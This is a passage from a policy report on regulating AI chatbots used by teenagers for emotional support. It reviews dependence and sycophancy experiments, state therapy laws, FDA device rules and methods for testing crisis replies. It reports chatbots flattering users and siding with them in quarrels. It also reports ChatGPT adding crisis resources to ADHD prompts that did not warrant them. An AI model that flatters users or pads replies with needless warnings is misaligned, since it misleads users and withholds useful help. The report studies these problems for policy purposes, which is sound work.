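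These accounts show how dependence might feel and why some teenagers would lose something under a ban, but not how common dependence is. Hopelab deliberately over-represented LGBTQ+ young people and young people of colour, and recruited some participants because they used AI for support. Figueroa does her interviews partly through Hopelab, so her participants may overlap with Hopelab's. The closest thing to a national figure comes from a Rithm Project survey, cited by Hopelab, which found that nearly half of teenagers who use AI for emotional support turn to it more often than to people. The survey does not show whether those teenagers used to turn to people more.

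Some users may depend on chatbots because they have nobody else to turn to, and making chatbots less appealing would not change that. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbot users, participants tended to express dependence after they had confided a problem and received support. One felt sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

### What experiments have found

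*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and the chatbot ran on its GPT-4o model. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use.

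Because people were assigned to groups at random, differences between the groups at the end were probably due to the kind of chatbot or conversation they got. The differences were small. After adjustment for time spent, people who used the expressive voice scored about 0.11 points lower on a five-point dependence scale than people who used text. People given personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those who chose their own, although one might fear that personal conversations would increase dependence.

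Even these figures do not isolate the effect of the assignment. People assigned a voice chatbot talked to it for longer, and adjusting for time spent can distort the comparison because the assignment itself affected that time. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* summarises the study as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

The more alarming result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent. They adjusted for how lonely and dependent each person was at the start, but not for what happened later. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have both felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so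 it cannot show whether using one raises dependence in the first place. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* calls the study the most direct evidence for its theory, which suggests that the theory had little evidence behind it.

Dependence was also low, with an average score after a week of 1.45, where 1 is the minimum. Older participants tended to end up more dependent than younger ones, which is another reason not to apply the results to 14-year-olds.

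*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that chatbot design matters. In the main trial, 1,364 US adults each got a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where easy approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

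By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The gap between their willingness to ask friends and family for advice and their willingness to ask the chatbot was also 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They did not spend less time with other people. The two effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, but participants were randomly assigned to their chatbot. The effects were no stronger in people with weak social ties, which favours a rule that covers every user over one that covers only those who seem vulnerable.

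Only one of these experiments included adolescents, and they judged transcripts rather than chatting with a chatbot themselves. In *I am here for you* (2025), Kim, Xie and Yang showed 284 American parents and their children aged 11 to 15 two short transcripts about a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In the "relational" version, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the "transparent" version, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings. Among the adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. A smaller share of parents preferred the relational version (53.4%). Adolescents rated the relational chatbot as emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5), and those who preferred it had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the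 transparent one.

Kim and colleagues' conclusion that adolescents found both styles similarly helpful is shaky. If it is right, a company could remove the warmth with little loss of helpfulness. But the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than for trust, although only the trust result was statistically significant. The study also cannot show that closeness to a chatbot in a transcript leads to dependence on a real one.

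Figueroa also says that agreeable chatbots give less accurate answers. She is probably referring to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), by Ibrahim, Hafner and Luc Rocher, which *Nature* published in 2026. The researchers had replies rewritten to be more empathetic, reassuring and informal without changing the facts. Models trained on these replies became less reliable and more sycophantic. The study supports her claim, though it examined warmth rather than agreeableness in general and tested models, not users. It also suggests that the reassuring tone many teenagers value may make the advice worse.

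Both weeks-long trials used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may flatter users more or less than it did. A similar trial with teenagers and a current chatbot would need careful ethical review, but companies already test changes on their users.

### What would break the rules in Adam's Law

Adam's Law turns much of Figueroa's demand into specific rules. Some require default settings for children's accounts, which an inspector could check on a phone. Others require the operator to take "reasonable measures" to prevent certain behaviour in what the chatbot writes. A single flattering reply would therefore not by itself break the law, but a pattern of them probably would if the operator had done little to prevent it.

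The examples below are illustrations and do not come from the law.

| Rule | Clear failure | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| No memory across conversations by default | The chatbot brings up last week's quarrel in a new conversation | A 15-year-old reopens last week's conversation and carries on |
| No push notifications by default | A character's message lights up the phone at midnight | The operator sends the same message by email |
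| One hour per continuous session by default | The chat runs on past 60 minutes | The child closes the app for two minutes and starts again |
| Two hours a day by default | The chat continues into a third hour | The child opens a second account |
| No excessive praise or flattery | The chatbot calls an ordinary homework answer brilliant, again and again | It tells a child she was right in a quarrel when she was not |
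| No claim to understand the child through a special relationship | It says that nobody else knows her as it does | It says that it understands how she feels |
| No encouraging reliance for emotional support | It tells her to bring every worry to it first | It says that it is always there to listen |

The memory rule is less strict than it looks. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may store conversations so the child can continue them later, as long as it does not use them to build a lasting profile. A 16-year-old who keeps returning to one very long conversation would therefore have most of what memory offers. The text also seems to allow memory by default at that age if the operator has effective controls to stop it from weakening the safeguards. At any age, the operator may keep information that enables "user preferences", and it could argue that this covers much of what a lonely teenager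 says about herself.

Evidence for the memory rule is indirect. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, yet people using the sycophantic one still felt better understood as the weeks went by. Memory may strengthen that feeling, but removing memory will not help much if the chatbot keeps flattering users.

Removing memory could also hurt children who already depend on a companion. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* complained to a chatbot that it no longer sent the messages and poems it used to. JCOTS lists grief and distress among the harms that an update can cause by changing a chatbot's persona. When the rule takes effect in July 2027, some Californian teenagers may find that a companion has lost its memory of them overnight. Adam's Law does not require operators to warn them, and a legislature copying the rule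 should add that requirement.

The time limits are easy to check but poorly aimed at dependence. Suppose a 15-year-old confides in a chatbot for 20 minutes every night. She spends about 122 hours a year doing this but uses only a third of the session limit and a sixth of the daily one. A classmate who revises chemistry with the same chatbot for 70 minutes reaches the session limit. The study by Fang and colleagues found a link between heavy use and dependence, even though its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, far below California's limits. The daily limit also covers only one operator's chatbots, so a teenager can move on to another company's.

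A rule aimed at dependence could count the days on which a child raises emotional problems instead of the minutes she spends chatting. If she had done so on, say, ten of the past 14 days, the chatbot would suggest a person she might talk to and offer to help her plan what to say. The chatbot would not need to remember the conversations, but the operator would have to classify them, which is a real intrusion on her privacy. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a prompt works.

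The flattery rule does not cover most of what the experiments tested. Ibrahim and colleagues defined sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning. A chatbot can do that without praising the user, by treating the user's side of a quarrel as true. Ambrose quotes an earlier version of the bill that barred "excessively sycophantic" responses, which might have covered this. The enacted wording, "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", is easier to apply but narrower.

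A legislature that wants to limit how readily chatbots agree with children could require them to raise the other person's likely point of view when a child asks who is right in a quarrel. An inspector could test this by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and checking whether the chatbot tells both children that they did nothing wrong. Hopelab suggests requiring chatbots to offer several options instead of one strong recommendation, so that teenagers still decide for themselves.

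The rules on a special bond and on reliance would change what the relational chatbot in Kim and colleagues' transcripts could say. Its statement that it cares looks like a claim to be capable of emotion, which Adam's Law tells operators to prevent. Its promise to be there "anytime" is true, but a court could see it as either plain information or encouragement to rely on the chatbot. A cautious operator would remove both statements and might also remove ordinary kindness, although the law does not prohibit a chatbot from comforting a child. A guidance note with examples of acceptable replies would help.

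Adam's Law largely omits one part of Figueroa's demand. Outside a crisis, it requires operators to stop chatbots from discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to an adult, but it does not require chatbots to encourage this. Requiring encouragement might not reduce dependence much by itself. In Fang and colleagues' study, an automated classifier found that about 23% of the text chatbot's messages reminded users of the value of human connection, more than in either voice version. Text users still scored slightly higher on dependence than voice users once the researchers adjusted for time.

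### The objections from ITIF

Ambrose objects to rules like these, and her objections differ a good deal in strength.

She calls government time limits blunt. She argues that they undermine parents, lead to more age checks and invite First Amendment lawsuits, and that children can get around them by using a second account or a friend's. California's version partly addresses her concern about parents, because a parent who links an account can change the limits, but nothing in the law prevents children from evading them.

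The best argument for time limits is that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken during long conversations, which has little to do with dependence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) cites the risk of "chatbot drift" in prolonged conversations to justify the bill's time and memory limits, and OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in this way. That is a reason to limit how long a single conversation can run before the chatbot starts afresh, perhaps with an exception for a child in crisis, but not to cap total daily use. Ambrose has the stronger argument on daily limits.

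Ambrose argues that "addiction" is not a scientifically accurate term for chatbot use, and that comparisons with tobacco fail because cigarettes always harm children while chatbots vary. She is right about the term, since nothing in Fang and colleagues' results suggests that a typical user is addicted. But Figueroa's argument is about dependence, and a rule against chatbots that make children feel guilty for leaving does not require a medical diagnosis. Ambrose also objects to features that manipulate children into staying longer, such as rewards for time spent chatting, but she would leave them to parental controls.

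She argues that "sycophancy" is too vague a word to regulate, that users differ on what is polite and what is flattery, and that people like affirming chatbots. She cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice. The same study, by Cheng and colleagues, found that sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a conflict, according to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*. The fact that people like such advice is therefore part of the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 adults try all three styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that their chosen style gave the most useful advice.

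That result also weakens her alternative of letting users or parents choose the style, because many people would probably switch the flattery back on. Teenagers told Figueroa that they wanted to be challenged, but most of the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study picked the warmer transcript.

Ambrose adds that, according to Anthropic, only 9% of its chatbot's answers are sycophantic. At that rate, a teenager who gets ten answers a night would get nearly one sycophantic answer a night. An average can also obscure higher rates in the conversations that matter here, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which sycophancy was most common in relationship advice. Her point about vagueness is stronger, and is a good reason to base the rule on behaviour that two inspectors would judge the same way, such as a chatbot siding with both children in the same quarrel.

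### AI notices and AI literacy

Adam's Law requires operators to tell children that they are talking to an AI and to repeat the notice periodically during "extended interactions". The law does not define how long an extended interaction is, so a child who chats for 20 minutes a night might never see a reminder. Figueroa thinks such notices are not enough.

An experiment with 2,610 adults supports her view. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had participants discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a permanent banner stating that the chatbot was AI, not human. The banner had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the chatbot, how right they thought they were or whether they intended to repair the conflict.

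A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less and were slightly less likely to say they would use it again, which could matter for dependence, but they were just as convinced that they had been in the right. Participants had one conversation each, so the study cannot show what repeated notices do over months, and it did not include minors.

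A reminder might work better inside the conversation. Adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study seemed to feel less close to the chatbot that told them AI has no feelings, but that chatbot also used a more neutral tone throughout, so the reminder may not explain the difference. On this evidence, legislators should not count the AI notice as protection against dependence.

Figueroa and Ambrose both support AI literacy teaching. The classroom evidence for it is encouraging but concerns schoolwork. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. Two days later, both groups solved science problems with a chatbot. They were given suggested questions, some of which the researchers had made too vague to get a good answer. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the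 vague questions, against 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9% in the other group.

The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and nobody knows how long the benefit lasted. More importantly for limiting emotional dependence, Clerc and colleagues left out how to spot sycophancy and when not to use AI. Ibrahim and Cheng's team also cites a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

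Spotting a wrong answer in science is also easier than resisting a flattering answer about oneself. One young adult, comparing ChatGPT favourably with a therapist, told Hopelab that it "knows what you want to hear". Lessons on emotional use would therefore have to do more than explain that chatbots flatter. Pupils could describe the same quarrel to a chatbot from each side, compare the answers and then discuss the quarrel with a classmate. Before making such lessons compulsory, a state could try them in some schools and check a few months later whether pupils had become more willing to talk to a person about a problem.

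## Separating emotional support from treatment

Whyte's proposed ban on diagnosis and treatment would apply to any chatbot that the FDA has not reviewed as a medical device, including general-purpose ones. The FDA's authority over a chatbot now depends mainly on what its maker intends it for.

### How device law treats chatbots

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, officials can infer that intention from the maker's statements, the product's design and the way the maker distributes it. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, but a teenager asking ChatGPT about depression does not by itself make ChatGPT one.

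The test is harder to apply when a platform hosts characters that present themselves as therapists. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* lists Character.AI's "Licensed trauma therapist" among products that purport to provide mental health care. Users create many of the characters on that platform, so the company could say it never intended to offer therapy. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) quotes a "chatbot therapist" that wrote, "Forget the professional advice for a moment".

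The AMA does not want companies to escape review by adding a disclaimer. Its reason, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026), is that a chatbot can move from casual conversation to something close to therapy within a single session.

Congress has excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued in January, allows a company to claim that its app helps users relax or manage stress. The company may also say that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety, but not that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder. The same breathing exercise app can therefore be a wellness product or a medical device, depending on what the company claims. Diana Zuckerman, president of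 the research group NCHR, told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that this distinction is flawed because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis. Her remarks appear in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

A company that does want to sell treatment usually needs FDA authorisation, for which there are three main routes:

- **510(k) notification**, for low to moderate risk. The company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
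- **De Novo classification**, for low to moderate risk where no such product exists.
- **Premarket approval**, for high risk. The company must independently demonstrate safety and effectiveness.

The first chatbot for depression would probably need one of the last two. If it went through De Novo, makers of later chatbots could use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with it, so the evidence the FDA accepted for the first product would affect all the others.

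The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot to support mental health, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* dated 20 November 2026 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have an FDA designation that allows faster review. The designation does not guarantee authorisation, but a parent could easily confuse the two. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page from an app company, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition.

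Some products may still reach patients without authorisation. *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026) reports that an FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts selected devices from certain requirements while their makers collect data through Medicare. *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (Yesil Science, 2026) names two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, among the four participants. The pilot covers depression and anxiety only alongside clinician-supervised treatment. Medicare mainly serves people over 65, so the data will reveal little about teenagers.

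The FDA is also still working out its approach, so a state that ties its rule to FDA review is relying on a standard that does not exist yet. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on how to assess and monitor generative AI devices (FDA, 2026), and it had received hundreds by November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

### Four state laws

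From July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child's physical, mental or behavioural health. Like Whyte's proposal, this requirement applies however the company markets the chatbot. The law exempts a chatbot designed for those purposes and "regulated by" the FDA as a medical device under federal device law and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health privacy law.

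That exception has two drafting problems. It uses the word "regulated" rather than "authorised", so a company in the TEMPO pilot could argue that it qualifies without having passed a full review. And the FDA does not enforce HIPAA, which binds health care providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. A company that sold an authorised chatbot directly to families might fall outside HIPAA and so lose the exception. A clearer text would require FDA marketing authorisation for the child's age group and set out the privacy duties separately.

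Illinois, Nevada and Utah all passed laws on AI therapy in 2025, and all three protect adults as well as children.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting work but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, but exempts self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. It has no exception for FDA-authorised devices, so even an authorised chatbot could not treat a patient on its own.

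Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 prohibits companies from representing that an AI system can provide professional mental health care. It also prohibits systems specifically programmed to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. That wording is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that gives therapeutic advice without being specifically programmed to do so.

Utah's House Bill 452 permits mental health chatbots and regulates how companies run them. It applies to chatbots that the supplier presents as able to provide therapy or help treat a condition, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. Suppliers must tell users that they are talking to AI, and the bill limits suppliers' advertising and their sharing of what users write.

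### Three messages from a teenager

Suppose a 16-year-old girl writes to a general-purpose chatbot on three different days. On the first day, she says her best friend has stopped speaking to her. A reply that comforts her and suggests how to start a conversation with the friend is not treatment in any ordinary sense. Illinois's phrase "improve" mental health could conceivably cover such a reply, but the operator is not offering therapy.

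On the second day she writes that she has felt low for two weeks and no longer enjoys anything. The chatbot could say that two weeks is long enough to be worth telling a doctor, and ask whether she is safe. It could add that doctors look for these signs when they assess depression. It could instead tell her that she has depression, or start her on daily exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour.

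Whyte's ban on suggesting conditions appears to rule out all but the first of these replies. California's wording could allow the second, because explaining what doctors look for is not the same as diagnosing her. The last two replies look like attempts to diagnose and treat.

There are good reasons to stop a chatbot from telling a teenager that she has depression. Medical Economics describes a study in which 21 leading models diagnosed 29 standard cases. They got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but more than 80% of the time failed to produce an adequate list of conditions that might explain the symptoms. That list matters when a teenager has typed only two sentences. Low mood can also come from substance use or a metabolic disorder, neither of which a chatbot can test for.

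Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can stop her antidepressant because it makes her feel numb. A safe reply would tell her not to stop suddenly, explain that side effects are a good reason to call the prescriber or a pharmacist, and ask about any thoughts of suicide. Giving her a schedule for cutting the dose would be dangerous. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI in which a 39-year-old man alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him instructions on doses and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor. His claims have not been tested in court.

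The table gives the most natural reading of each rule for a general-purpose chatbot. Other laws, such as those against practising medicine without a licence, may also apply.

| Rule | Quarrel with a friend | Two weeks of low mood | Stopping an antidepressant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whyte's proposal | Comfort and advice | Urge her to see a doctor; do not suggest depression or treatment | Send her to the prescriber; recommend no drug or dose |
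| Federal device law | Any reply | Any reply, unless the maker intends the product to diagnose or treat | Same |
| California | Comfort and advice, without excessive flattery or encouraging reliance | General information and referral; no diagnosis or course of therapy | General safety information and referral; no personal dosing plan |
| Illinois | Comfort and advice | Information, if the operator does not offer therapy | Same |
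| Nevada | Any reply that does not claim to be professional care | Probably any reply, on the same condition | Same |
| Utah | Any reply | Any reply; extra duties if users would reasonably take the product for therapy | Same |

California's rule handles these messages best, but an operator afraid of lawsuits might still refuse to discuss low mood or medication at all. The protection in Adam's Law for information about unsafe circumstances may not cover those subjects. A legislature copying the law should therefore also protect general information about mental health conditions and the safe use of prescribed medicines.

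### What trials of therapeutic chatbots have measured

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot from Dartmouth. Its developers first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but the replies were unsafe or ineffective, so they switched to CBT conversations written by experts. For the trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to either four weeks of Therabot or a waiting list.

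Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The published effect sizes, which express the gap between groups in standard deviations, were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorders. An effect size of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. But the depression figure depends on the method, and dividing the 3.5-point gap by the standard deviation of participants' changes (about 6 points) gives roughly 0.6.

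A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while people with a chatbot get attention and expect to improve. The FDA's advisers wanted stronger comparisons for this reason. Therabot's team also read every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial tested a chatbot supervised by clinical staff, which a teenager using ChatGPT doesn't have.

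An earlier trial with a better comparison found a smaller effect. Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2017) assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28 to either Woebot, which then used scripted replies, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more in the Woebot group, with an effect size of 0.44, but anxiety did not differ between the groups.

Neither trial included minors. Nicol and colleagues (2022) tested a version of Woebot on adolescents aged 13 to 17, but with fewer than 20 participants, far too few to show whether it works.

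The evidence was still thin in late 2026. According to GAO, some companies report completed or ongoing randomised trials, but experts want more high-quality studies and consider it too early to substitute any chatbot for professional care. Evidence on harms is also limited. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August review of 119 papers that catalogued 22 types of harm from chatbots but could not establish how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how they affect users.

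These trials help to interpret the high ratings in the two RAND surveys. In November 2025, 91.7% of young users found a chatbot's advice somewhat or very helpful, compared with 92.7% in the earlier survey, according to Open Minds' *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice*. In the Therabot trial, the waiting-list group had no chatbot but still improved more than 40% as much as the treated group. If those people had been using ChatGPT while they waited, many would probably have credited it for their improvement. Flattery from chatbots could raise the ratings further. Users could therefore give high ratings whether chatbots help them, make no difference or do some harm, and no trial has measured which applies to teenagers using general-purpose chatbots.

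### What a strict rule would cost

The case for access is strong even without good trials. Over a third of Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health workers (Bory, *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots*, 2025). Powell's *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (2026) cites a report in which young patients waited an average of four months for an assessment, therapy or medication management. The FDA's advisers acknowledged that a therapeutic chatbot could give coping tools to young people who cannot see a therapist because of stigma or their parents' resistance (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025).

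The same advisers wanted much stronger evidence for young users than for adults, including large paediatric trials. They also wanted continuous oversight by a clinician, and were strongly uncomfortable with chatbots treating young people without it. In its question to the advisers, the FDA defined this group as anyone aged 21 or under, which covers the RAND survey's entire age range. Such trials take years, and under California's rule children could not get treatment from a chatbot in the meantime.

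For an adolescent with untreated depression, a chatbot should be compared with no treatment rather than with a good therapist. The waiting-list trials are therefore more relevant to her than their critics allow, although the participants were adults. If a supervised chatbot worked as well for teenagers as Therabot did for adults, delaying it would leave many of them ill for longer than necessary, but the delay would protect them if the chatbot missed a suicidal crisis or kept a family from seeking care. Nobody has the data to compare the harm the delay would cause with the harm it would prevent.

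A legislature can make the wait less harmful by limiting the ban to personal diagnoses, courses of treatment and dosing advice. The girl in the example would still get comfort, an explanation of what her symptoms might mean and help with telling a parent or doctor. She would lose the programme of exercises, which matters if she has no other care. Exempting supervised trials approved by an ethics board could shorten the wait. Whyte's ban on even suggesting a condition goes too far, because learning that low mood can be a treatable illness may lead her to ask for help.

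Rosemary Martoma of Boston Children's Hospital and colleagues surveyed 572 parents of children aged 5 to 17 in November 2025. Powell reports that 76% were not too comfortable, or not comfortable at all, with AI-powered treatment for their children. The parents cared most about accurate diagnosis, empathy, a medical professional's recommendation and privacy, and less about cost and waiting times. Those whose child had received behavioural therapy in the past year were more comfortable with AI-powered treatment, but everyday chatbot use made no difference.

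These answers show a preference for clinical oversight, but they do not show that chatbots are unsafe. The researchers asked about treatment, not about teenagers confiding in ChatGPT, which many parents don't know their children do. Waiting times may also matter less to parents whose children are well than to those whose children are waiting for treatment.

### Confidentiality, data and advertising

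Whyte argues that these conversations are clinical data and that the law should protect them as such. A teenager may tell a chatbot the same things she would tell a psychiatrist, and a leak would do the same harm in either case. But HIPAA generally does not apply to a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public. In its April letters, the AMA also asked Congress to keep outside trackers from accessing the data and to add safeguards for AI agents that can access a user's email or calendar.

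Adam's Law partly protects children's personal information. An operator may not sell personal information it gathers from a child through the chatbot. It may use or share the information only as necessary to provide the service, protect safety or security, or comply with the law, except where the law separately allows more. The text does not mention training new models, and a company could argue that training helps "maintain" its product. A drafter who wants to prevent training on children's information should prohibit it explicitly.

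Whyte wants no advertising in minors' conversations, but California's rules allow some. They ban advertising based on a child's activity across other sites and services, and they ban targeting a child with personal information from the chat. An operator may still show labelled, age-appropriate advertisements that reflect the child's "expressed interest in goods or services" during the session. A girl who writes only that she cannot sleep has expressed no such interest, but if she adds that she might try a sleep app, an advertisement for one appears to be lawful, even during a conversation about her low mood. Banning advertisements in any conversation about mental health would close that gap, though operators would have to classify conversations to comply.

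Adam's Law gives users aged 18 to 21 none of these protections. Utah's limits cover adults, but only on mental health chatbots, so they would not apply to most use of general-purpose chatbots.

Parents might still be able to read a teenager's chatbot conversations if a law treated them as clinical data. HIPAA usually lets parents see a minor's medical records, with exceptions for some care that minors can consent to themselves. Adam's Law also preserves parents' right to request a child's personal information from a company. Most young users in the RAND survey had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for advice, so a law that gives these conversations clinical status should specify when a parent may read them.

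## Testing chatbots and enforcing the rules

Most of the rules described so far concern what a chatbot writes, and a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. An inspector therefore has to talk to it many times, the way a teenager would, to find out whether it flatters teenagers or misses signs of a crisis.

### How to test a chatbot

Testers should use accounts registered to minors, because operators often give those accounts different safeguards. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, testers at its Youth AI Safety Institute use such accounts to pose as a range of teenagers, from curious to vulnerable to provocative, with any protections the product has for minors turned on.

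Testers can send the same scripted messages to two chatbots, or to one chatbot before and after an update. They can also play a character in an open conversation and react to each reply. This can expose failures that script writers did not anticipate, but it is harder to repeat exactly. A good test includes both methods, and the conversations need to be long.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) showed why chatbots need to be tested in long conversations. Its testers worked with Stanford psychiatrists and assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI across 13 mental health conditions. The chatbots often replied well to a single clear message but did much worse when symptoms emerged gradually over a conversation. Common Sense Media rated all four an unacceptable risk for mental health support and advised teenagers not to use them for emotional support.

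Companies object that such results predate their latest updates. The objection is fair, since a year-old rating may not describe the current product, but repeating the same test after each major update would address it.

Testers also need to repeat each conversation. If a chatbot fails with probability *p* in each run, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 5% and 60 runs, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Sixty runs without a failure are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 5%, but not that it is much lower. Dividing 3 by the number of runs, if none failed, gives the approximate highest plausible failure rate.

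| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance that a chatbot failing 1% of the time would get this result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |

A 1% failure rate matters for a popular product, because 100,000 messages a year from teenagers in crisis would lead to 1,000 bad replies. Testers need to send many different messages and repeat each one many times. Repeating a single message, even 3,000 times, could miss failures that are concentrated in a few questions, as they were in the 30-question study of suicide-related answers.

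Clinicians should decide before the test which messages call for a crisis referral, and then rate the replies without knowing which chatbot or version produced them. At least two clinicians should rate each reply, and the testers should publish how often the raters agreed. If the raters agree on only 90% of replies, nobody can say with confidence whether a chatbot has met a 95% pass mark.

### What OpenAI promised teenagers and what testers found

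On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI places users in it automatically if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates they are under 18. The company promised break reminders, new eating disorder alerts for parents with linked accounts, and Quiet Hours, when parents can shut off the app. It also said ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

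Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT's teen accounts in July and early August, so it could resend the same messages after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account.

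| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

Common Sense Media's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the third row, where a reply that only urged a girl to tell her mother counted as a miss. The drop from 77% to 74% is too small to show that the product got worse, because the margin of error on the change is about 8 points if each prompt counts as one independent observation.

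The drop in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, but it was concentrated in a few topics. For depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%. The share of suicide and self-harm replies that gave any resource stayed at 88%, well below the 95% that Common Sense Media requires.

ChatGPT also gave crisis resources to users who did not need them. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) warranted them, but ChatGPT included them in 27 of its replies.

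The clinicians judged many of ChatGPT's crisis replies to be sound. The chatbot generally refused to give self-harm methods or eating-restriction plans, and it also refused explicit romantic and sexual role-play.

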